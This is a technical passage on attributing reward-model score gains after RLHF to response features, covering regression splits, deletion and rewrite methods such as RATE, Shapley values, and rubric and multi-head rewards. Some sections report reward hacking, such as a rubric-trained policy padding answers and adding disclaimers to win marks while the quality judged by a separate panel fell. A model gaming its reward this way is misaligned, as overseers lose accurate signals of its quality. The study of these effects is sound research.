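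A worse problem occurs when a bucket contains responses from only one policy, because it then has no before-and-after difference to average. Suppose the starting policy writes 90% short responses scoring 0.0 and 10% medium ones scoring 0.5. The trained policy writes 10% medium responses scoring 0.7 and 90% long ones scoring 1.6. The gain is 1.46, but only the medium bucket can be compared, and it holds a tenth of each policy's responses. If the analyst assumes no change within the unmatched buckets, the non-length gain is 0.02, or about 1% of the total. If the analyst assumes they changed as much as the medium bucket, it is 0.20, or 14%. The analyst can't tell which estimate is closer, because the data include no long responses from the starting policy.

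Singhal and colleagues had this problem on WebGPT and Stack, where the length distributions hardly overlapped, so they trained more policies with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the responses closer to where they started. The non-length share was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack. The broad pattern held, but these figures describe different policies from the original ones. On WebGPT, the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20 while the non-length gain rose only from 0.02 to 0.03, so the non-length share rose mainly because the total fell.

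Wider buckets also increase overlap, but they let more length variation into the within-group part. The analyst can instead sample the starting policy many more times until it fills the rare buckets, then weight the results by that policy's true share in each bucket. If the run saved intermediate checkpoints, the analyst can split the gain from each checkpoint to the next and add up the parts, because neighbouring checkpoints overlap more than the starting and final policies do.

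### From groups to regression

Grouping becomes impractical with many features. Ten features with three levels each define 59,049 groups, and 500 responses from each policy would leave nearly all of them empty. Regression gets round this by assuming that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score per unit:

$$r(x,y)=a(x)+\sum_j \beta_j\,\phi_j(y)+e(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_j(y)$ is the level of feature $j$ in the response, $\beta_j$ is its coefficient, $a(x)$ is a constant for each prompt, and $e$ is the part of the score that the listed features fail to predict. Averaging over each policy's responses to the same prompts and subtracting gives

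$$G=\sum_j \beta_j\,\Delta_j+(\bar e_1-\bar e_0)$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the feature shift and $\bar e_0$ and $\bar e_1$ are the average prediction errors for the two policies. A feature's contribution is its coefficient times its shift, and the difference between the average errors is the remainder.

The grouped split is a special case of the regression split. If the only features are yes-or-no indicators of which group a response belongs to, each coefficient is a group's mean score, and averaging the two policies' coefficients gives Kitagawa's formula, as Oaxaca and Sierminska show for yes-or-no outcomes. The two methods also work well together. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) groups jobs by occupation, industry and seniority to measure how much of a change came from a different mix of jobs, then uses regression to find which characteristics of the mix were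 responsible.

A feature with a large coefficient can still contribute little to the gain. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes this point about poverty: race may strongly predict who is poor in a given year, but explain little of the change in the poverty rate if the population's racial mix has hardly changed. Similarly, correctness may have a large coefficient, but it contributes nothing to the gain if the policy is correct no more often than before. A feature that becomes much more common also contributes nothing if its coefficient is zero.

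### Choosing the responses to fit

The coefficients depend on which responses the analyst uses to fit them. Suppose training raises mean length from 200 to 300 words and the mean number of headers from one to three, and the gain is 0.80.

| | Feature shift | Coefficient, starting policy's responses | Contribution | Coefficient, trained policy's responses | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
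| Length, per 100 words | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Headers, each | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Remainder | | | 0.30 | | 0.40 |

The same reward model produced both sets of coefficients, but they can differ because a real reward model is not linear. For example, it may reward extra words in short answers but hardly at all in long ones. The coefficients can also differ because a feature missing from the list correlates with length in one policy's responses but not in the other's.

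The choice of which group's coefficients to use can even reverse a conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) compared hospital deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care records. With linear regression, switching from one sex's coefficients to the other's changed the sign of at least one part of the split in 27 subsets. Only 2 of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level, so most could have been noise. In one subset, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of that gap using the women's coefficients and −0.7 points using the men's, though the second figure was not clearly different from zero. The paper recommends reporting both versions, because an average can hide a difference in sign.

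Fitting one regression to both policies' responses together can credit a feature with a gain it didn't cause. Suppose length has no effect on the score, and training makes responses 100 words longer and, by improving their accuracy, raises the score by 1 point. If length has a standard deviation of 50 words within each policy, a regression on the pooled responses with length as its only feature gives a coefficient of 0.5 points per 100 words. Half of the gain is then attributed to length, only because the longer responses came from the better policy. Adding an indicator for which policy wrote each response fixes this. The length coefficient falls to zero, and the full 1-point gain goes to the remainder until accuracy is included as a feature.

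More flexible models do not remove the problem. In the hospital study, TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data, produced sign changes in 76 of the 139 subsets, and 19 of them were significant at the 5% level. Flexible models also need a further method to divide their predictions among the features. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) tests two common methods on examples with known answers. In one example, the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ in both populations and only the average of $x_1$ differs. Functional ANOVA, which splits a function into a separate component for each set of features, finds a change in how $x_1$ affects the outcome because it centres the component on a different average in each population. A decomposition that does not depend on the population avoids this error. For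 a reward gain, that means using one fitted function for both policies and measuring every feature from one fixed reference point.

### Correlated and omitted features

When two features nearly always occur together, regression cannot reliably separate their effects on the reward model's score. If every extra header comes with about 50 extra words, for example, coefficients that attribute most of the reward to headers may fit the data almost as well as coefficients that attribute most of it to length. The two estimated contributions vary widely from sample to sample while their sum stays fairly steady, so it is safer to report only the sum.

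The usual warning sign is a high variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R_j^2)$, where $R_j^2$ is the share of feature $j$'s variance that the other features predict. At a value of 5, $R_j^2$ is 0.8 and the coefficient's standard error is about 2.2 times what it would be if the features were unrelated. Many analysts drop features with values above 5. The remaining coefficients then look more stable, but those of correlated features now include some of the dropped feature's reward. Removing one feature from the text and scoring the response again can separate effects that regression cannot.

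Omitting a feature from the list causes the same kind of error, and its size can be calculated. Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 points per 100 words and 0.4 points for each invented statistic, but the analyst measures only length. In the responses used for fitting, each extra 100 words comes with half an invented statistic on average, so the fitted length coefficient is $0.1+0.4\times 0.5=0.3$ per 100 words. If the trained policy adds 100 words and two invented statistics to its average response, the score rises by 0.9 points. The regression attributes 0.3 of this gain to length and leaves 0.6 unexplained, although length contributed only 0.1 and the invented statistics contributed 0.8.

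The large remainder at least shows that something is missing. If the policy had added only half a statistic, the gain would have been 0.3 and the remainder zero, but the attribution to length would have been just as wrong. A small remainder is therefore weak evidence that the list of features is complete. A large remainder has more than one possible cause. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to gaps between ethnic groups and between genders in the UK, describes the unexplained part as a mixture of unobserved factors and differences in how the observed factors relate to the outcome.

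### SEAL and retrained reward models

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) applied regression to reward models directly. The researchers took 160,800 pairs of responses from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and used GPT-4 Turbo to label each response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were target features, which the training was meant to instil. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were spoiler features, which a reward model might pick up by accident. Two versions of an open reward model then scored every response. The earlier version had been trained on three other datasets, and the later one on this dataset as well.

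For each version, the researchers regressed the scores on the features, with a separate constant for each prompt, and dropped features with a variance inflation factor above 5. They called the coefficients feature imprints. The imprint for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, so harmlessness went from lowering a response's score to raising it, other features being equal. The imprint for helpfulness rose from 0.79 to 1.08, and the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

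Some of these figures are less reliable than others. When two other language models relabelled 1% of the data, they largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness, but their labels for eloquence and sentiment had little or no correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's. The coefficient for coherence went from 0.23 to −0.38. The negative sign more plausibly reflects coherence's overlap with other features, such as helpfulness, than the later model penalizing coherent answers.

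A second regression used what SEAL calls the reward shift. For each pair, the earlier model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses form a point on a plane, and the later model's scores form another. The reward shift is the angle between the lines from the origin to these two points. It ignores size, so it would be zero if the later model doubled both scores. It also depends on the two models' arbitrary zero points. The regression linked harmlessness to shifts in opposite directions depending on whether the preferred or the rejected response was harmless.

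SEAL's reward shift is a change in the reward model. The responses stay the same, so every feature shift $\Delta_j$ is zero and there is no policy gain to attribute. The feature imprints can still serve as coefficients for attributing a policy's gain, if the analyst measures the feature shifts on a policy trained against the same reward model. Suppose such a policy's share of harmless responses rises from 90% to 95%, and its share of eloquent ones from 30% to 70%. Harmlessness contributes $2.09\times 0.05\approx 0.10$, and eloquence contributes $0.81\times 0.40\approx 0.32$, despite its smaller coefficient. This assumes that the imprints hold for the policy's responses as well as the dataset's.

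Both kinds of change occur at once when developers retrain the reward model between rounds of policy training. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the old and new reward models, standardised on the same reference responses, and let $\bar r$ be the average of their scores. The change from the starting policy's old score to the trained policy's new one is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_1]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_0]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\bar r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\bar r]}_{\text{change in the policy}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_1-r_0]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_1-r_0]\big)}_{\text{change in the reward model}}$$

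Calculating both terms requires scoring both policies' responses with both reward models. Suppose the mean scores are as follows:

| | Old reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Trained policy | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A training log that scored each round's policy with that round's reward model would show a rise from 0.0 to 0.5. The change in policy contributes 0.7, the average of its gains of 1.0 and 0.4 under the two reward models. The change in reward model contributes −0.2, the average of the changes it makes to the starting policy's score (+0.1) and the trained policy's score (−0.5).

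Only the policy's part should be divided among feature shifts. Regression can divide the other part among changes in the coefficients, by multiplying each change by the feature's average level across the two policies, measured from its mean in the reference set. If the length coefficient fell from 0.3 to 0.1 per 100 words, and the policies' responses averaged 100 words longer than the reference responses, length would account for the entire −0.2.

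## Removing a feature from the text and scoring again

Regression cannot separate the effect of headers from that of the extra words that come with them if responses rarely contain one without the other. An analyst can create the missing cases by removing one feature from a response and leaving everything else the same. Scoring the edited response then shows what the original would have scored without that feature.

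### The price of a feature

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, define the price of a feature as the average drop in score when they delete it. Let $y^{-k}$ be the response $y$ with feature $k$ deleted and every other character kept. With $z$ for the standardised score, the price is

$$p_k=\mathbb{E}\big[z(x,y)-z(x,y^{-k})\big]$$

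where the average runs over responses that contain the feature. For a feature that comes in numbers, such as headers, dividing by the mean number of items deleted gives a price per unit.

A price describes how the reward model scores a set of responses, and says nothing yet about the gain. To find the feature's contribution, an analyst deletes it from both policies' responses and compares the average losses:

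$$C_k=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[z(x,y)-z(x,y^{-k})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[z(x,y)-z(x,y^{-k})\big]$$

These averages run over all responses. The rest of the reward gain is the difference between the two policies' scores after the deletion. Responses that never had the feature lose nothing, so each policy's average loss is the price times the share of its responses that contain the feature. Suppose the prices are the same for both policies:

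| | Price | Share before | Share after | Average loss before | Average loss after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | 0.50 | 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bold text | 0.20 | 10% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

As with a regression coefficient, a high price contributes nothing unless the feature's level also shifts.

A feature can contribute to the gain without becoming more common if it adds a different amount to the score under each policy. For example, if 40% of both policies' responses contain summaries, and a summary adds 0.50 to the score before training and 0.60 after, summaries contribute 0.40 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.04 to the gain. As with a change within groups, the trained policy's summaries or the text around them must have changed.

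Rare features seldom add much to the mean score, even when they have a large effect on the responses that contain them. When Wang, Du and colleagues ran their eight deletion rules over 46,500 responses, the formatting rule changed 66.6% of them and the rule for remarks on the answer's own quality changed 0.3%. If a feature appears in 0.3% of responses and raises the score of each by one standard deviation, it raises the mean score by only 0.003 standard deviations.

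A feature's effect on the reward-model score also does not transfer well from one set of responses to another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained reward models to change the effects of chosen features. In one of these models, the effect of list markers was 0.94 standard deviations lower than in a control model when measured on the starting policy's responses, but only 0.20 lower on responses from policies after reinforcement learning. Attribution therefore requires measuring these effects on responses from the two policies being compared, not on a public benchmark.

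### Deleting by rule

A deletion rule finds a feature by its surface pattern and removes it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a short answer with four bold phrases and a two-item list. Their rule for headers and bold text turns the bold phrases into plain text but leaves the list markers, and their rule for list markers removes the markers but leaves the bold. Both rules keep the words the same, so any change in score must come from the markup.

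Such rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they work only for features that can be removed without changing the rest of the answer. No rule can remove a confident tone, because the tone comes from word choices throughout the answer. A rule also can't shorten an answer without removing something else. The eight rules used by Wang, Du and colleagues barely changed response length, so the researchers had to estimate its effect separately, by comparing training runs whose answers differed in length.

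Even a clean deletion can remove more than one feature. Cutting a closing summary also makes the answer shorter, so the drop in score includes whatever the reward model adds for an extra sentence or two. As a control, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary content by deleting one random sentence that contained none of their listed features. If deleting a one-sentence summary lowers the score by 0.30 and deleting a random sentence lowers it by 0.10, about 0.20 of the drop comes from the sentence being a summary.

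### Rewriting with a language model

To change a response's tone, sentiment or helpfulness, researchers usually give a language model an instruction such as "make this response less assertive and change nothing else". In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses along 15 attributes, including assertiveness, neutrality and verbosity. To limit the changes, they first asked it to identify the words relevant to an attribute, then to rewrite the response, focusing the rewrite on those words.

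The rewrites still changed a lot of the text. Their average word-level edit distance from the original, where 0 means no change, was 0.65 and 0.61 on two datasets of replies that were mostly one or a few sentences long, and 0.31 on the much longer answers in HelpSteer2. Rewrites without a target attribute averaged 0.81, 0.59 and 0.44, so naming an attribute kept the text closer to the original on two of the three datasets.

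Rewriting a response with a language model can reveal reward-model preferences that no deletion rule would find. When GPT-4o rewrote a refusal to help with betting on dog fights to make it disrespectful to the user, one reward model scored the new version higher. Two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, also scored some disrespectful versions higher.

Jiang and colleagues measured sensitivity by how often a rewrite reversed the reward model's choice between two responses. This avoids any problem with the scale of the scores, but it can't be used to divide up a reward gain, which requires the size of the drop in score. A drop of 0.5 reverses the choice when the response was ahead by 0.3 but not when it was ahead by 0.8, even though the feature was worth the same in both cases.

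### RATE: rewriting twice

Language models tend to tidy whatever they rewrite. They correct typos, smooth the grammar and improve the layout, even when told not to. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the price of the feature with the price of the tidying. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each response twice and ignoring the original's score. RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, and it works as follows:

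1. Label each response $y_i$ as having the feature ($w_i=1$) or lacking it ($w_i=0$).
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the response into the opposite state and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result back into the original state.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over the responses.

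With $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ into state $w$, the difference for one response is

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases} r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big)-r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } w_i=1\\[4pt] r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big)-r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w_i=0\end{cases}$$

Averaging the score change over the responses that had the feature gives the effect of removing it, which corresponds to how much the feature added to their scores, while averaging over the other responses gives the effect of adding it. These two effects can differ a good deal, and the overall average effect weights them by the number of responses in each group. The effect of removal, calculated on the trained policy's responses, is usually the most useful for explaining a reward gain because it estimates what those responses would have scored without the feature.

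One of the paper's examples shows why a single rewrite is not enough. A reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a film review that began with a vowel and had typos in about 30% of its words. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites and estimates an effect of zero.

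The same correction appears in eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of long answers to people's questions, which the paper prints with their scores. The feature is length, and four of the originals counted as short and four as long. Averaging the printed scores gives:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of length, one rewrite | Effect of length, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
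| Short originals | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Long originals | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | | | | 0.019 | 0.002 |

Most of the apparent score gain from length among the short originals came from the rewriting itself. Lengthening them and then shortening them again left their scores 0.025 higher than at the start. Eight answers are far too few to measure how much length affects this reward model's scores, but they show how large the error from a single rewrite can be.

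### What RATE assumes

The argument for RATE splits the score into two parts. One part, $a$, depends on the feature and on everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic. The other, $b$, depends on properties that rewriting may disturb, such as grammar. Let $v$ be the state of those properties in an original that has the feature, and let $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ be their states after the first and second rewrites. Then

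$$\text{one rewrite: } a(1)-a(0)+b(v)-b(\xi_1), \qquad \text{two rewrites: } a(1)-a(0)+b(\xi_2)-b(\xi_1)$$

If $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from the same distribution, the last two terms of the two-rewrite version cancel on average. The original's $v$ comes from a different distribution, so the one-rewrite version has an error that remains no matter how many responses the analyst collects.

The method needs two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. Second, the score must be additive, so fixing typos must change it by the same amount with the feature as without it. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, with bounded scores and independently sampled responses, the estimates are unbiased and become more precise as the sample grows.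 They present these conditions as sufficient, to show that the method can work in principle.

The assumption about direction fails when changing the feature also changes the facts. In one published example, the response listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares a student to do. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to what the degree is unable to prepare a student to do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the original meaning, and the score returned to 0.109. RATE attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, although the negative version was also factually wrong. Rewriting twice can't cancel this error, because only the first rewrite contains it.

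Some responses have no sensible opposite. One rewrite in RATE turned a neutral question about folding clothes into a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". RATE also reports that GPT-4o often answered a question instead of rewriting it, and adds an instruction against this. RATE offers no formal test of rewrite quality, so someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites.

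### Testing RATE against known answers

The main experiments use cases in which the true effect is known or should at least stay constant. In one, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, and gradually raised the share of misspelt words. The first letter should not affect the reward model's score. As the typos increased, both the single-rewrite method and a simple comparison of the two groups' average scores made an initial vowel look increasingly harmful, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

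Another test of RATE used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should be close to zero. The test varied which of about 9,000 reviews were included, so that the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The simple comparison's estimate changed with this artificial correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and RATE's hardly moved. A similar test on 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset introduced a correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of complexity was unknown but should not have changed with the sample. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, while the simple comparison's estimate rose.

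On widely used reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly a product of such comparisons. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because telling a model to lengthen an answer and change nothing else mostly measures the reward for padding, whereas a policy that learns to write longer answers usually adds details too. The finding is therefore compatible with the large length effects that Singhal and colleagues measured in trained policies. Anyone attributing a gain to length has to specify whether they mean the effect of padding alone or of length with its usual content.

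Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about 60 dollars, so expense is not a serious obstacle for one feature. The paper leaves open how an effect on the reward model carries over to a policy trained against it. For a gain that has already occurred, we can estimate a feature's contribution by multiplying its effect on the score by the measured change in how often it appears in the policy's responses. If RATE estimates that an assertive tone raises the score by 0.20, and assertive responses rise from 30% to 70%, tone contributes about 0.08 to the gain.

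### When two features do the same job

Deleting features one at a time can miss most of their combined effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took 18,537 responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning, all of which contained list markers as well as headers or bold text. Deleting the headers and bold text lowered the reward by 0.174 standard deviations, deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.028, and deleting both lowered it by 0.485. The single deletions add up to 0.202, or 42% of the joint loss, and the other 0.283 is lost only when both features are deleted.

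This is probably because the reward model gives higher scores to answers that look organised, and either bold text or a bulleted list provides most of that appearance. An answer that loses its bold text still looks organised if it has a bulleted list. For the same reason, adding one more bold phrase to an answer that already has a dozen raises the score by less than the average gain per phrase.

How much each feature receives now depends on the order of deletion:

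| | Headers and bold | List markers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold deleted first | 0.174 | 0.311 | 0.485 |
| List markers deleted first | 0.457 | 0.028 | 0.485 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.3155 | 0.1695 | 0.485 |

The 0.311 is the further loss from removing the list markers once the headers and bold text are gone (0.485 − 0.174). The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. With two features, it gives each one its single-deletion loss plus half of the interaction, and that half is 0.1415 here. The two values always add up to the joint loss, but the equal split is a convention, and nothing in the scores shows that headers actually contributed 0.3155.

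When the researchers deleted all formatting at once, they also joined the lines of each list into a paragraph, which neither single deletion did. Part of the 0.485 drop may therefore come from losing the line breaks. If merging the lines lowers the score by $m$, the true interaction is $0.283-m$ and each Shapley value falls by $m/2$. At $m=0.283$ there would be no interaction, and the two values would return to 0.174 and 0.028. Scoring one more version, with both kinds of markup deleted and the line breaks kept, would show how large $m$ is.

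The losses from removing features separately can also add up to more than the loss from removing them together. On the same responses, the average score of two stronger reward models fell by 0.313 when headers and bold text were removed, by 0.044 when list markers were removed, and by only 0.216 when both were removed. These models may give lower scores to half-formatted answers than to plain ones.

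These figures are the score losses from deleting features in the trained policies' responses. To attribute a reward gain, an analyst has to repeat the deletions on the starting policy's responses and subtract those losses. If the starting policy's Shapley values were 0.10 for headers and bold text and 0.05 for list markers, headers and bold text would contribute 0.2155 to the gain and list markers 0.1195. The rest of the gain would be the difference between the two policies' scores with all the listed features deleted.

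### Many features

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of features kept and deleted, so each added feature doubles the number of scores. Two features need 4 versions of each response, 8 need 256, and 20 need more than a million. With 500 responses from each of two policies, 8 features would take 256,000 scores. That is feasible with a small reward model if the deletions are rule-based, but using a language model to rewrite every response 256 times would be slow and unreliable.

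Two shortcuts reduce the number of versions to score. A response that contains only 3 of the 8 features needs just 8 versions, because deleting an absent feature changes nothing. For longer lists, an analyst can delete the features one by one in a few dozen random orders and average the drop in score when each feature is deleted. Fifty orders of 20 features take about 1,000 scores per response and leave some sampling error. This method still requires many partly edited texts, and some deletions affect others. For instance, removing formatting first can hide the heading that a rule uses to find a summary.

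Reporting single and joint deletions side by side is often enough. For 8 features, that means 8 single deletions and one deletion of all 8 together, or 37 versions if the analyst also deletes each of the 28 pairs. Wang, Du and colleagues did this for rent, without the pairs. Their joint version applied sentence-level rules first and formatting last, and they warned that the single shares overlap and are not additive. When the single losses add up to roughly the joint loss, the features probably act separately, though interactions of opposite sign can also cancel. When the single losses fall far short of the joint loss, as with headers and lists, the deletions support only a joint contribution for the group and a range for each member. The range is 0.174 to 0.457 for headers and bold text, and 0.028 to 0.311 for list markers.

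### Does the reward model score edited text reliably?

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the edited text may be unlike anything the reward model saw in training. A list without its markers becomes a series of fragments, and an answer without its headings may change subject abruptly. If the score falls because the text looks damaged, the method overestimates how much the feature adds to the score. The excess is not part of the policy's gain, since neither policy writes such text.

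Estimates of how much a feature changes the reward-model score can be badly wrong on unusual inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues first sampled some responses without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. They discarded the estimates from those samples, which were 2.6 to 3.8 times too high.

Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem of unnatural text by requiring rewrites to be grammatical, meaningful and close to the original, which rules out older techniques such as replacing words at random. But natural-looking text tends to require more changes, and each change can affect the score. RATE instead compares two rewrites, one with the feature and one without. Any penalty for sounding rewritten cancels if it is the same for both, but not if it applies only to the version without the feature.

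Deleting the feature from responses that have it and inserting it into responses that lack it gives a direct check on whether the editing itself affects the score. Suppose every edited text loses $u$ for looking odd, and the feature itself adds $p$. Deletion then lowers the score by $p+u$, while insertion raises it by only $p-u$. If deletion lowers the score by 0.30 and insertion raises it by 0.10, then $p$ is 0.20 and $u$ is 0.10. This assumes that insertions and deletions look equally odd and that the feature adds the same amount in both sets of responses. Even when those assumptions are doubtful, a large drop from deletion with no gain from insertion is a warning that the drop may overstate the feature's effect.

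Comparing the edited answers with real responses that lack the feature is better still, where such responses exist. The starting policy often writes them, and an analyst can check whether the edited answers resemble them in fluency and layout. Unedited responses can also differ from the reward model's training data. A trained policy may use far more bold text than any answer in the preference data, so the plain version could be closer to that data. A large difference in score between the two versions would then reflect how the reward model scores text outside its training data, but the policy would still have earned that reward.

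## Reading contributions from the reward's own parts

Editing a response always leaves some doubt about whether the reward model scores the edited text sensibly. An analyst who can see how the score is computed can avoid editing. If the score is a sum of parts, the reward gain is the sum of the changes in those parts, measured on the responses the two policies actually wrote.

### Rewards made of named criteria

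The simplest case is a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met ($g_k=1$) or not ($g_k=0$). When all the weights are positive, the score and the gain are

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad G=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}\,\big(\bar g_k^{\,1}-\bar g_k^{\,0}\big)$$

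where $\bar g_k^{\,0}$ and $\bar g_k^{\,1}$ are the shares of the starting and trained policies' responses that meet criterion $k$. There are no coefficients to estimate and there is no remainder.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with rewards of this kind. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with a weaker verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the responses but took no part in training.

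They also sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts by what each one asks the verifier to check. Multiplying each type's share of the weight by the change in how often responses met it gives its contribution:

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
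| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |
| Other | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.4% | 0.1 |
| All | 100% | 29.2% | 42.7% | 13.5 |

The rows add up to 13.6 because of rounding. The marks, and therefore the gain, appear to come from the panel rather than the training verifier. Nearly all of the gain came from criteria that require something to be present. Disclaimers made up 8.4% of the weight but about a fifth of the gain, probably because a disclaimer is easy to add whatever the question.

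Mean response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over the same run. The table has no row for length, but longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that require content (correlation of 0.53 across checkpoints, within prompts). The split divides the gain exactly among the criteria, but it doesn't show which features of the text met them. The editing methods can test whether a shorter answer could have earned the same marks.

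The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The rating instructions tied factual correctness to the number of false claims, and a longer answer has more chances to make them. Responses that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20) but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The trained policy may therefore have been about as likely as before to get any given claim wrong, while making many more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present these links as correlations, not as proof that the rubric's design caused the decline.

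An exact split can still contain the verifier's mistakes. In the medical run with the weaker verifier, all three panel members rejected 39% of newly credited criteria (by weight) early in training and 65% late in training. With the stronger verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit when a response met only one of two required conditions. Marking the responses again with a better verifier separates marking errors from the rest of each contribution. If specific facts contribute 6 points under the training verifier and 4 under the panel, the other 2 are marking errors.

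### Reward models with several heads

A multi-headed reward model gives a response several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness, and then combines them. The open model ArmoRM, one of two that Nadaf (2026) examines in *reward-lens*, has 19 heads and a gate that sets their weights for each prompt. With $s_j$ for the score from head $j$ and $a_j(x)$ for its weight, the gain is

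$$G=\sum_j \mathbb{E}_x\Big[a_j(x)\,\big(\bar s_j^{\,1}(x)-\bar s_j^{\,0}(x)\big)\Big]$$

A head's weight has to be multiplied by its change in score on each prompt before averaging over prompts. Suppose the correctness head has a weight of 0.8 on coding prompts and 0.2 on chat prompts, and its score rises by 1 on coding prompts only. On an even mix of the two, it contributes 0.4. Multiplying its average weight (0.5) by its average rise (0.5) would wrongly give 0.25.

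Each head is trained on human or model ratings of one quality and named after it. If raters gave longer answers higher marks for correctness, the correctness head may have learned to reward length. To check the labels, the analyst can reuse the edits described earlier, changing one attribute at a time and recording the change in every head's score. If correcting a factual error raises the correctness score by 0.4 and padding the answer raises it by 0.3, a rise in that score during training could come from either. A useful second check is to compare each head's scores with new human ratings of the same quality, especially on responses of equal length.

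Nadaf provides some indirect evidence by listing, for each of four kinds of preference pair, such as safety and verbosity, the ten internal components that contributed most to the score difference. Any two lists shared nine or ten components in a Skywork model with a single score, and six to eight in ArmoRM. ArmoRM therefore separates these qualities somewhat better, but still uses mostly the same components for them. The comparison used ArmoRM's combined score, so it doesn't establish what any single head measures.

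### An exact identity for an ordinary reward model

Most reward models return one number with no named parts. That number still comes from a simple last step. The network turns the prompt and response into a vector of activations $h(x,y)$, and the score head multiplies it by a fixed weight vector $w$ and adds a constant:

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b$$

Averaging over each policy's responses to the same prompts and subtracting removes the constant:

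$$G=w\cdot\big(\bar h_1-\bar h_0\big)$$

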